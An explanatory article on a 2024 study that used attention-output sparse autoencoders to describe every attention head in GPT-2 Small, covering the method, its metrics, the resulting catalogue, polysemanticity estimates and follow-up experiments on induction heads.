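# Cataloguing every attention head in GPT-2 Small with sparse autoencoders

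## What did the authors set out to describe, and what is an attention-output SAE?

GPT-2 Small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards and makes it a common test case in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained neural networks have learned. Its 144 attention heads carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. By early 2024, researchers had explained some of these heads, usually by tracing how the model performs one narrow task. It was still unclear what the other heads do, and what the explained heads do on ordinary text.

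On March 6, 2024, Robert Krzyzanowski, Connor Kissane, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda published *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs* on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI alignment. They labelled it an interim report. The work came out of the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs newer researchers with mentors. Krzyzanowski inspected the heads, Kissane ran the follow-up experiments, and Conmy and Nanda supervised.

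The paper's main claim is that a person can briefly describe every head by reading the ten features most closely tied to it in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into simpler parts. Judged this way, more than 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

The post is the third of four that Conmy (2024) collected as the series *Attention Output SAEs*. The series began with an SAE for one attention layer of a two-layer model. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* then extended the technique to all twelve layers of the larger model, and the catalogue of heads uses those twelve SAEs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, June 2024) restated and extended the series, with Joseph Bloom as an additional author. Kissane and colleagues presented it at a workshop of ICML, a machine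 learning conference. The definitions and figures for the SAEs come from this paper, which gives more technical detail than the post.

### What an attention head computes

GPT-2 Small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. It keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream, for each token position. The model has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads, and every layer adds its output to the residual stream (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*). Each layer also has a block of ordinary neurons (an MLP) that works on one position at a time, so only the heads move information between positions.

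A head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, and the weights add up to one. This set of weights is its attention pattern. From the residual stream at each of those positions the head also computes a value vector, which in GPT-2 Small has 64 numbers. The z vector is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For head *j* at position *t*:

$$\mathbf{z}_j(t) = \sum_{s \le t} A_j(t,s)\,\mathbf{v}_j(s)$$

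Here $A_j(t,s)$ is the weight that the head gives to position *s*, and $\mathbf{v}_j(s)$ is the value vector at that position. An output matrix then turns the z vector into 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 10.7 is the eighth head of the eleventh layer.

Several types of head already had names when Krzyzanowski began reading:

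- A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it.
- An induction head, on meeting token A again after an earlier "A B", attends to B and makes B a more likely prediction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain that it works together with a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it.
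- A duplicate-token head attends from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence and signals that the token is a repeat.
- A name mover head attends to a name earlier in the text and copies it to the output.
- A successor head moves a token one step along an ordered sequence, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found such heads in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.
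- A copy suppression head lowers the probability of a token when earlier layers are predicting it and it has already appeared in the text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues described the type in *Copy Suppression* (2023).

### Why a single head is hard to describe

Most of these descriptions started from a narrow task, and a head's behaviour on one task can mislead. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to end a sentence, and found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that consistently pushed against the correct answer. They speculated that the heads might help the model hedge its predictions. McDougall and colleagues later examined 10.7 across the whole training distribution and found copy suppression, which means that the head pushes down words that have already appeared in the text and that other heads are promoting. The correct name in the naming task meets both conditions,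 so the head pushes it down too. Their account explains 76.9% of the head's impact.

Head 10.7 has one main role, which made a full account feasible. Gould and colleagues found several roles for the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, another small language model. They took 128 random passages from the model's training data and looked for places where the head helped to predict the next token. Succession was the most common use, but it accounted for only 38% of the reduction in loss (the model's prediction error). The head also produced acronyms, copied earlier tokens and favoured numbers larger than one already in the text. Interpretability researchers call a component with several roles polysemantic, and one with a single role monosemantic. More recently, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head with three unrelated uses in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude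 Haiku 3.5. The head links the two halves of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and helps to measure the width of a line of text.

The opposite difficulty arises when one role is spread over several heads. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan proposed this idea, called attention head superposition, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). They trained very small one-layer models on sequences in which patterns of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, then C comes next" appeared more often than chance. They focused on sets of patterns in which different current tokens attend back to the same earlier token but require different outputs. One head cannot store several of these without errors, because the part that writes the output receives no information about the current token. When the data held more incompatible patterns than the model had heads,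 training spread each pattern over at least two heads, so examining one of those heads alone would reveal only fragments of several rules. The Anthropic team later found flaws in this toy model, so it is a weak guide to real models.

Evidence for superposition across heads in trained language models is suggestive. In the two-layer model that opened the series, Kissane and Krzyzanowski found a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which". Several heads contribute to it, and the top three all draw mainly on the word "Which", though not always on the same occurrence. They declined to say whether this counts as superposition. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues ran a broader test on an 18-layer model in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a network to imitate an attention layer, once with features that could draw on any mixture of heads and once with each feature tied to a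 single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. They called this a moderate update in favour of superposition. A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example in a real large language model. They also point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, because it can write in many directions at once and so keep unrelated roles apart without help from other heads.

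### What a sparse autoencoder offers instead

An SAE avoids the assumption that the head is the right unit. Kissane and colleagues take the z vectors of all twelve heads in a layer and join them end to end into one vector of 768 numbers, $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$. The SAE then writes this vector as a sum of learned directions:

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}})$$

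Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length one. The number $f_i$ measures how strongly feature *i* is active on the current token; it is never negative, and for nearly all features it is zero. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every input, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the part of $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$ that the SAE fails to reproduce. To compute $f_i$, the SAE multiplies $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$ by a learned set of weights, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total activation, which drives most activations to zero. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making activations small and directions long.

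Most of the GPT-2 Small SAEs have 24,576 features, 32 times as many as the vector has dimensions; those for layers 5 and 7 have 49,152. Researchers hope that a dictionary this large, with only a few features active on each token, will contain directions that each have one meaning. Kissane trained each SAE overnight on a single A100 GPU, using activations from 128-token passages of OpenWebText. The training procedure periodically reset features that had almost stopped activating so that they could learn something else.

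One well-studied feature, from the two-layer model, activates on the second "black" in a text that has already contained "blackboard", and raises the probability of "board". More generally, it activates on a repeated token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text. To check for simpler explanations, Kissane and colleagues tested it on a sentence about fingernails on a chalk–, where the model predicts "board" with high confidence although it has not appeared earlier. The feature was inactive there, but became active once they added an earlier "chalkboard". Its strong activations matched this repeated-token pattern closely, while many of its weak ones did not. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the pattern occurred and the feature was inactive, and on inspection "board" was not a sensible continuation in any of them.

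The same layer holds hundreds of similar features, each for a different predicted token. Luger and colleagues see this as a drawback of the method, since copying by induction may be better understood as one behaviour than as hundreds of separate directions. Anyone interpreting the features has to group the related ones together.

Training one SAE on the joined vector $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$ lets it capture features that several heads build together, which separate SAEs for each head would split into pieces. Kissane and colleagues expect an SAE trained on the layer's final output to find the same features, since that output is a linear transformation of $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$. But the output matrix adds the heads' contributions together, while the joined vector keeps each head in its own block of 64 positions. The catalogue depends on this separation, because it lets a feature's direction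 show how much of the feature belongs to each head.

An attention-output SAE describes what the heads write. The z vector already includes the attention pattern, and as Jermyn and colleagues observe, features of attention outputs do not help explain how that pattern forms. An SAE can show that a layer has copied "board" from an earlier position, but not why a head attended to that position.

### How well the twelve SAEs perform

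For each layer, Kissane and colleagues report the average number of features active on a token, the share of the model's loss that the SAE recovers, and the share of sampled features that a human could interpret.

| Layer | Features in SAE | Average active | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24,576 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 24,576 | 20 | 78% | 87% |
| 2 | 24,576 | 16 | 90% | 97% |
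| 3 | 24,576 | 15 | 84% | 77% |
| 4 | 24,576 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 49,152 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| 6 | 24,576 | 19 | 82% | 77% |
| 7 | 49,152 | 19 | 83% | 70% |
| 8 | 24,576 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| 9 | 24,576 | 21 | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | 24,576 | 16 | 85% | 80% |
| 11 | 24,576 | 8 | 89% | 63% |

To measure loss recovered, the researchers run the model three times: unchanged, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real z vectors, and with those vectors set to zero (zero ablation). Then

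$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0%. If a hypothetical model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.1 with the SAE and 3.5 with the layer's output set to zero, the SAE would score 80%.

The score depends heavily on the loss of 3.5 from zero ablation. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a constant, and zeroing removes that constant as well as the informative variation. Replacing the output with its average does less damage. If this raised the loss only to 3.3, the same SAE would score 67%, so zero ablation is the more lenient baseline.

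*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an SAE with 16 million features scored 98.2% against zero ablation on GPT-4, yet with that SAE in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. That SAE worked on the residual stream, where zeroing wipes out everything the model has computed so far, so zero ablation probably inflates scores less for a single attention layer. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge the problem but kept zero ablation to stay consistent with earlier work, and they advise others to report the raw losses as well. The 99% for layer 0 and the 78% for layer 1 are also not directly comparable, because zeroing does a different amount of damage in each layer. *SAEBench* (2025) still includes the measure, but treats the balance between sparsity and accuracy as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

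The interpretability figures rest on human judgement. Two authors examined 30 randomly chosen features per layer, leaving out dead features, which were not active even once in 100,000 inputs. For each feature, they looked at the 20 passages that activated it most, a sample of passages that activated it less, and the tokens it made more likely. They counted a feature as interpretable only if a clear pattern held throughout. On average across the twelve layers, 80% of the features they examined were interpretable.

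Thirty features is a small sample from a dictionary of 24,576. In layer 8, the raters could explain 18 of the 30 (60%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 77%. That interval is entirely below the intervals for layers 0, 2 and 4, so layer 8 does seem harder to interpret than those layers. It overlaps with the interval for every other layer, and the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

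## How were features matched to heads, and what does the catalogue say?

Each SAE covers a whole layer, so its features do not come assigned to heads. Before describing single heads, Krzyzanowski and his co-authors used the SAE's weights to work out which features belong mainly to which head.

### Scoring heads by the SAE's weights

A feature direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has the same layout as the joined vector, so cutting its 768 numbers into twelve blocks gives one slice per head, $\mathbf{d}_{i,0}$ to $\mathbf{d}_{i,11}$. A long slice means that the feature, when active, accounts for a lot of that head's output. Kissane and colleagues turn this into a score called weight-based head attribution. For feature *i* and head *k* it is

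$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=0}^{11} \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a slice. The twelve scores of a feature add up to one, so a feature spread evenly over the layer would score 1/12, or about 0.083, for every head.

A feature can score well below one even when one head dominates it. The squared lengths of a feature's twelve slices add up to one, so if a hypothetical feature's slice for one head has length 0.9, the other eleven share a squared length of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If they share it equally, each has a length of about 0.131, and the first head's score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 11 × 0.131), or about 0.38. The post's real example is feature 29342 in layer 7, which scores 0.49 for head 7.9. If its other slices were equal, head 7.9 would account for about 91% of the squared length.

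A high rank does not always mean that a head is the feature's main source, because many short slices in other heads lower its score more than one long slice does. Suppose a second invented feature lies entirely in two heads, with equal slices of about 0.707. Each head scores 0.5, more than the 0.38 for the head that held 81% of the first feature.

An earlier test by the same researchers suggests that the score nevertheless tracks what heads do. They took the 158 features in layer 6 that had at least half of their weight attribution on head 6.9, a known induction head. They then checked each feature on 200 examples to see how often it was active where induction should make it active. Of the 158 features, 117 were active at least 60% of the time. None of the features in a random sample with less than 20% of their attribution on 6.9 reached that threshold.

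### Reading the top ten

For each head, the researchers ranked the features of its layer by $h_{i,k}$ and kept the top ten. Krzyzanowski then viewed each feature in a dashboard built on a visualisation tool by Callum McDougall. Besides the example passages and favoured tokens used to judge the SAEs, the dashboard shows the feature's score for all twelve heads and marks the earlier tokens that contributed most to its activation. He looked for a theme shared by several of the ten features and recorded it as a possible role of the head.

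The 144 heads required 1,440 readings, counting a feature once for each head where it ranked highly. He writes that he did not spend much time on each head and looked at the example passages fairly shallowly. Nobody repeated the grouping independently, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have chosen the same labels.

Ten features also cover only a small part of a head's output. If each of the 24,576 features in a typical SAE belonged to only one head, a head would have about 2,000 on average. The ranking has no minimum score, so every head gets ten features, even if they all fit it poorly. Krzyzanowski labelled head 1.8 as tracking long-range context, but noted that its weight attribution was very weak.

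Because the procedure favours features that rely mostly on one head, it can miss work that several heads share. Kissane and colleagues show one such feature in layer 2, which activates on the token after "Dave". Four heads score above 0.1 for it, but none scores above 0.18. Such a feature is unlikely to reach any head's top ten, although it may be a good description of what the layer does.

### Splitting an activation among heads and tokens

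The weight score is a fixed property of a feature. Direct feature attribution (DFA) instead takes the feature's activation on a particular text and splits it into contributions. The weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ by which the SAE multiplies the joined vector also divide into twelve slices, so the product is a sum with one term for each head:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}} = \sum_{j=0}^{11} \mathbf{w}_{i,j}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_j$$

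The superscript "pre" marks the value before the SAE sets negative values to zero. That step leaves positive values unchanged, so for an active feature the terms add up to its activation, apart from a constant that the formula omits.

Writing out each z vector as its weighted sum of value vectors gives the contribution of the token at position *s* to the feature's activation at position *t*:

$$\text{DFA}_i(t,s) = \sum_{j=0}^{11} A_j(t,s)\,\mathbf{w}_{i,j}^{\top}\mathbf{v}_j(s)$$

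This treats the attention weights $A_j(t,s)$ as given.

The labelling relied heavily on the second formula, because it separates features that look alike from their activations alone. Duplicate-token and induction features are both active on repeated tokens, but the largest contribution comes from the earlier copy of the token for a duplicate-token feature and from the token after that copy for an induction feature. DFA also showed that the features of head 8.1 draw on a preposition earlier in the text, and the output they promote most is that same preposition.

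DFA could also have produced the ranking, by measuring how much of the variance in a feature's activation each head's contribution explains over many texts. In the two-layer model of the first post, for example, head 1.6 explained 94% of the variance of the "board" feature. The researchers think this would probably be a better ranking than the weight score, since it measures what heads contribute on real text. They did not use it because it takes more computation. The model has to process a large body of text, whereas the weight score needs only the SAE's weights.

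The researchers compared the two rankings on a few randomly chosen heads and found them correlated, with head 4.5 as their example. For some heads, including 8.5, the rankings differed among the top features, which determine the label. They therefore recommend ranking by explained variance in any reproduction. The label for 8.5, compound constructions such as "either A or B", deserves less confidence than most.

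### The catalogue, layer by layer

Broadly, features become more abstract up to layer 9 and less abstract in later layers. This is one reader's impression of the groupings, not a measurement of abstractness.

In layers 0 to 3, most features concern single tokens and word pairs. The top six features of head 0.1 are all variants of "of". Other early heads have features for a particular verb or part of a phrase about an institution, and some have features for the topic of the text. Six of the ten features of head 0.8 are topic features, including one for texts about cars. From layer 4 onwards, the features involve more grammar, such as families of related verbs, and ways of describing something as typical or extreme.

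Layers 5 to 7 contain the clear induction heads. The other heads in layers 5 and 6 were the hardest to describe. Raters could explain a larger share of the sampled features in these two layers than in layers 7 and 8, so the difficulty may have been in finding a theme that united a head's ten features. Layers 7 and 8 add phrases of reasoning, comparisons of size or quantity, and relationships of time and distance.

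The most complex concepts appear in layer 9, where head 9.2, for example, has features for death, diagnosis, feminism and safety. Layer 10 still has some complex groups, including statements about physical position and about what would have happened. Layer 11 mostly makes grammatical adjustments and completes word pairs. Simple features such as single tokens and web addresses still appear in the later layers, since the trend describes only what is distinctive about each layer.

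The table gives a selection from the catalogue. The descriptions follow the paper, except for head 11.4, which comes from the post. Some of the counts also come from the post. A dash means neither source gives a count.

| Head | Pattern in the top ten features | Features that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The word "of" | 6 |
| 0.5 | Repeated tokens | 9 |
| 3.0 | Repeated tokens | 8 |
| 4.11 | The previous token | 10 |
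| 6.9 | Induction | 10 |
| 7.9 | Reasoning and justification ("just because", "in fact") | 8 |
| 8.1 | Copying prepositions | 10 |
| 8.5 | Compound constructions ("either A or B") | – |
| 9.0 | Specific concepts, such as things done to eyes | 10 |
| 9.9 | Copying, usually of names, with some induction | 10 |
| 10.5 | Counterfactuals and tense ("if", "would", "had") | – |
| 10.6 | Official titles | – |
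| 11.3 | Long-range context | – |
| 11.4 | Copying a single letter | 9 |

The labels differ in breadth. The label for head 8.1, "copying prepositions", is specific enough to predict when the head should act. The label for 9.0 covers actions involving eyes, what is happening to time, and where someone should focus, which don't obviously belong together. For 11.3, the post also includes a guess at the purpose, that tracking the wider context may help the model adjust its confidence.

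Krzyzanowski and colleagues read the heads from the first layer to the last and counted 39 (27%) with surprising groupings that no earlier head had shown. The count depends on the reading order, since only the first head with a given pattern counts as new, and on what the annotator found surprising. Still, it suggests that the familiar types of head cover only part of what attention does in this model. The preposition copier was one of the patterns the researchers had not seen described before.

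### Comparison with known head roles

Earlier research had already assigned roles to some heads, which gives a partial check on the labels. Krzyzanowski and colleagues list nine heads whose known roles they recovered:

- induction: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10
- previous token: 4.11
- duplicate token: 3.0
- succession: 9.1
- copy suppression: 10.7

For example, the evidence on head 9.1 came from *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, in which Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how the model continues "If today is Monday, tomorrow is".

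The texts disagree on one detail. Both the post and the paper say that the features recovered two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6. Yet the paper's table names three, 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, and so does the list above. Neither document explains the difference. The table and the list agree with each other, so three is probably the right count. (The difference between 5.1 and 5.5 became a study of its own.)

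The post also says that the annotator mostly did not know beforehand which heads others had studied, which makes the matches somewhat more impressive. But an earlier post in the series, which Krzyzanowski co-wrote, had already linked features to heads 3.0, 5.5, 6.9, 9.1 and 10.7 and named the known role of each. His own team had therefore recently written about the roles of five of the nine recovered heads.

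Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) provide a newer list that allows a wider comparison. Their paper, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, assigns 36 heads of GPT-2 Small to seven classes. They started from the roles that Wang and colleagues found in indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". For three of the classes, they then made new measurements of attention on 128 sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once. They scored each head by its average attention to the position that defines the class, such as the previous token.

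Nineteen heads appear both in this list and in the paper's table of notable heads. The descriptions agree for nine of them.

| Class in Yamagiwa and colleagues | Heads in both lists | Same role in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.5, 3.0 | 0.5, 3.0 |
| Previous token | 2.5, 2.9, 3.2, 3.6, 4.11 | 4.11 |
| Induction | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 | All five |
| Name mover | 9.9 | 9.9 |
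| Backup name mover | 10.1, 10.6, 10.10, 11.3 | None |
| S-inhibition | 7.9 | None |

The match is best for induction. The five heads that Krzyzanowski labelled as induction heads have the five highest induction scores in the model, from 0.85 to 0.94, and the next head scores 0.47. The match also holds for head 0.5, which Wang and colleagues had not included among the duplicate-token heads of their circuit. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it has the highest duplicate-token score of any head, 0.70.

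Of the five previous-token heads in the table, the method identified only head 4.11, which gives almost 99% of its attention to the previous token. The other four give it between 33% and 41%, and their labels describe the content of phrases. Head 2.9, for example, is labelled as following an entity and what it did. The previous-token description and the phrase label may both be correct, because the first is about where a head attends and the second is about what it writes, and a head can build a feature about a phrase by attending one token back.

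Head 0.1 shows the same contrast. Wang and colleagues classed it as a duplicate-token head, while Krzyzanowski found mainly features related to "of". Its duplicate-token score on random tokens is only 0.13, and on average it gives 92% of its attention to the current token. A first-layer head that mostly reads the current token should have features for single words, so the "of" label fits its usual behaviour better than the duplicate-token label does.

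The other disagreements all involve roles that come from the IOI task. Head 7.9 is an S-inhibition head there. S-inhibition heads carry information to the end of the sentence that "John" is a repeat, which makes the name movers attend less to "John" and so more to "Mary". The catalogue's description of 7.9, "reasoning and justification", does not reflect this role. The post notes that some IOI heads lacked the expected features, and suggests that the IOI role may not be the main task of these heads. Head 10.7 supports this idea, since *Copy Suppression* explained its puzzling behaviour on narrow tasks by a broader role. The idea is also plausible for the backup name movers, which take over the copying of names when the regular name movers are disabled and could easily have a different main task the rest of the time.

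A second possible explanation for 7.9 is that the SAEs in layers 7 and 8, where all four S-inhibition heads are, failed to learn the features that carry the IOI role. In that case, no ranking of features could have revealed it. Kissane and colleagues tested each SAE on IOI by replacing the layer's real output with the SAE's reconstruction. The model's preference for the correct name stayed about the same in layers 1 to 6 but fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8.

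Yamagiwa and colleagues assign each head one class but warn that many heads have several functions, so a mismatch with their classes does not show that a catalogue label is wrong. The labels for head 4.7 conflict more directly. Krzyzanowski called it a weak or non-standard duplicate-token head, but its duplicate-token score is not among the ten highest, even though the tenth is just 0.02. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe it as an identity head, in which each position attends largely to itself, and find that its weights are closely aligned with those of many other heads. The two accounts could be compatible if 4.7 passes on information about repeats that head 3.0 wrote one layer earlier, but nobody has tested this.

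They also looked for the tokens most closely aligned with each head's output weights, which offers a rough check on heads outside the known classes. For 10.6, which Krzyzanowski associated with official titles, many of the top tokens concern politics. For 8.5, the top tokens are punctuation marks such as "?" and "!", which have no clear connection with "either A or B". The check is limited, because when Yamagiwa and colleagues examined which tokens the heads promote in ordinary web text, the results had no meaningful interpretation.

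## How many heads do more than one job, and do the descriptions survive independent tests?

Krzyzanowski also judged how well each head's ten features fitted together. Kissane and colleagues report the totals:

| The head's ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Clearly in two groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

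The claim that more than 90% of the heads are polysemantic is based on every head outside the first row, 130 of 144 (90.3%). These include the eight heads that had only one or two stray features. Counting those eight as single-role heads lowers the figure to 122 of 144, about 85%.

The paper counts 14 heads as candidates for having a single role. Its table of notable heads marks 11 of them, including the induction head 6.9, the previous-token head 4.11 and the preposition copier 8.1. The post's version of the table also marks 2.3 and 4.7. Neither document explains why those two marks were dropped while the total stayed at 14.

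### Is 90% a lower bound?

A head appears to have several roles if its top ten features include unrelated ones, since it contributes heavily to each of them. But a head whose top ten are all related may still have a second role whose features rank eleventh or lower, so the paper calls its figure a lower bound. If a tenth of a head's features served a second role and the top ten were a random draw, they would miss that role about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). The real ranking could miss a role even more often if several heads share it.

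However, 90% is a true minimum only if all 130 heads have several roles, and Kissane and colleagues give two reasons why some might not. Ten features may be too few to reveal an abstract pattern that unites them, and the SAE may have learned some misleading features. Either problem could make a head with one role appear to have several. The figure is therefore better read as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

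The number of heads with more than one job also depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of head 5.10 track the context of a passage and make words related to that context more likely. Krzyzanowski labelled the head polysemantic because some of the contexts are unrelated, but the researchers acknowledge that one could also call it a general context head with a single role.

The annotator was more lenient with other heads. Head 9.0 is one of the 14 candidates, even though its concepts are only loosely connected. So is head 10.10, whose label combines completing capital letters with "some context tracking". Reclassifying 5.10 alone would change the total by less than one percentage point. But heads 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 11.3 are also unmarked and have labels about context, so a broader definition might reclassify several heads at once.

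The number of heads that seem to do only one job can depend heavily on how broad the categories are. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, a larger model, into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. Only one head gave almost all its attention to a single operation. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads gave almost all their attention to a single family. These categories describe where a head attends, not what it writes, so the counts are not comparable with the 90%.

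A yes-or-no count also treats a head with two roles like a head with ten. The researchers regard polysemanticity as a matter of degree and think a head with a few roles may still be worth studying in full, as McDougall and colleagues did with head 10.7.

### Removing head 10.2

The count relies on SAE features, so Kissane and colleagues checked one mixed head, 10.2, by a method that does not use an SAE. The head's top features suggested two unrelated jobs. One was copying a digit from earlier in the text, as when "Image 2/8" makes the 8 in "Image 5/8" more likely. The other was completing web addresses by predicting plausible pieces of the string of letters and digits after something like "pic.twitter.com/".

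Kissane built a synthetic dataset for each job. In the first, a noun and a digit appear, followed by filler text and then the noun again, after which the model should repeat the digit. In the second, each text is a shortened Twitter link ending in a random identifier, and he measured the model's loss on that identifier. He then zeroed the output of each of the twelve heads in layer 10, one at a time, and recorded the average change in loss. Removing 10.2 raised the loss most on both datasets.

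To repeat the digit, the model has to retrieve a particular token from earlier in the text. When it completes a random identifier, it has no earlier token to retrieve and can only predict the kind of characters that such strings contain. It is hard to see one narrow role covering both tasks, so head 10.2 is a convincing example of a polysemantic head.

The main weakness of the test is its use of zero ablation, which also removes the head's average output and so could raise the loss on almost any text. Replacing the head's output with its average instead of zero, or adding a third dataset on which 10.2 should not matter, would have separated this effect from the effect of removing the two specific jobs. In the LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, the two kinds of ablation pointed to different heads as the one most responsible for an SAE feature in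 a Gemma model.

Head 10.2 was also not chosen at random from the 130. For other heads, the researchers searched OpenWebText for examples of the suspected behaviour and got messier results. They partly attributed this to descriptions that were too broad, such as "succession" for a head that handled only succession of integers. Some labels in the catalogue may be too broad as well. The experiment on head 10.2 confirms that its features correctly revealed two jobs, but the count for the other 129 heads still rests on one person's reading of their features.

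### Two induction heads in the same layer

A more thorough test examined heads 5.1 and 5.5, both induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had noticed that language models contain many induction heads that seem to do the same thing, and it was unclear why a model would need so many. The SAE features suggested that these two differ in how much of the earlier text has to match.

Suppose a text mentions a "hot water bottle", then a "cold water tap", and ends with "hot water". A head that matches only the last token, "water", could attend to both "bottle" and "tap", since each followed an earlier "water". A head that matches two tokens could attend to "bottle" alone, since only "bottle" followed "hot water". This pattern is usually written A B C … A B, where the head should predict C. Kissane and colleagues call the behavior long-prefix induction when at least two tokens match and short-prefix induction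 when only one does.

The hypothesis came from comparing the words before each strong activation of a feature with the words before the earlier token that contributed most to it. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 each had a feature that predicts a hyphen by induction. All the top examples for 5.1 had a long match, with four matching tokens in the strongest, while most examples for 5.5 had only one. Four experiments without SAEs then tested the hypothesis.

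Kissane generated sequences of random tokens with repeated passages of different lengths, so that the meaning of words could not help. For each head he measured the induction score, which is the average attention to the token that induction predicts will come next. When only one token matched, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 and head 5.5 scored about 0.7. When two or more tokens matched, head 5.1's score rose above 0.7, while head 5.5's rose much less.

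This also explains why the difference is easy to miss. Both heads scored at least 0.85 in the test by Yamagiwa and colleagues. That test repeats a whole sequence, so two or more tokens match at every position after the first token of the repeat. It therefore measures almost only long-prefix induction, which both heads do well.

A head might attend to a token without having much effect on the model's output, so Kissane also measured how much each head's output directly raises the model's score for the correct next token (direct logit attribution). This rose sharply for head 5.1 as the match grew beyond one token, but stayed roughly constant for 5.5.

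Kissane next tested the heads on a random sample of ordinary text from the training distribution. He kept the cases where a head gave more than 0.3 of its attention to a token other than the start-of-text marker, and counted how many tokens matched in each. Head 5.1 mostly did long-prefix induction, and 5.5 mostly did short-prefix induction. The results were similar with other thresholds.

**Shortening the match.** Long matches in natural text often come from headings, names and other repeated phrases, so 5.1 might be responding to that kind of text and not to the length of the match. To rule this out, Kissane took real examples of long-prefix induction and replaced the A in "A B C … A B" with a random token, so that only B still matched. In the earlier example, this would mean replacing "hot". The average induction score of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43. A random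 word in the middle of a sentence could disturb any head, but 5.5 kept attending to the right token in the same altered texts. (In its account of the last two experiments, the post twice prints 5.1 where it means 5.5. The paper has the correct labels.)

The evidence for this pair is much stronger than for most of the catalogue, because four different measurements agree and one of them involved directly changing the supposed cause. The pair also shows that the features can reveal a difference that standard tests miss. But it explains only part of the apparent redundancy, because the experiments did not cover the model's other induction heads, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. The random-token test also gave signs of both kinds of head in a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, though the post describes this only as a hint.

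### Do induction heads in other models specialise?

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues had already found long-prefix induction in a two-layer model without MLPs, in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), although Kissane and Krzyzanowski did not know this when they began. Goldowsky-Dill's team tested explanations of the model's two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, by feeding unrelated text into every route through the network that an explanation treated as unimportant and checking whether the loss stayed the same. On their scale, 100% means the loss did not change on any example, and 0% means the explanation does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant.

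The explanation that these heads choose where to attend by matching a single token scored 52.5%. Allowing them to use the last three tokens raised the score to 59.5%. The researchers also saw a head in the first layer that attends to several recent tokens, which could supply the extra context. Kissane and colleagues interpret this study as finding long-prefix induction in both heads, in contrast to the division of labour in GPT-2 Small. But the scores are for both heads together, so they do not show whether one relies on long matches more than the other.

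Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found a second role for head 1.5, which they call parroting. The head makes the model more likely to predict certain earlier tokens, such as names, again, whether or not the preceding words match. Adding routes for parroting raised the share explained by their full account from 55.2% to 73.5%. So even a well-known induction head in a very small model can be polysemantic.

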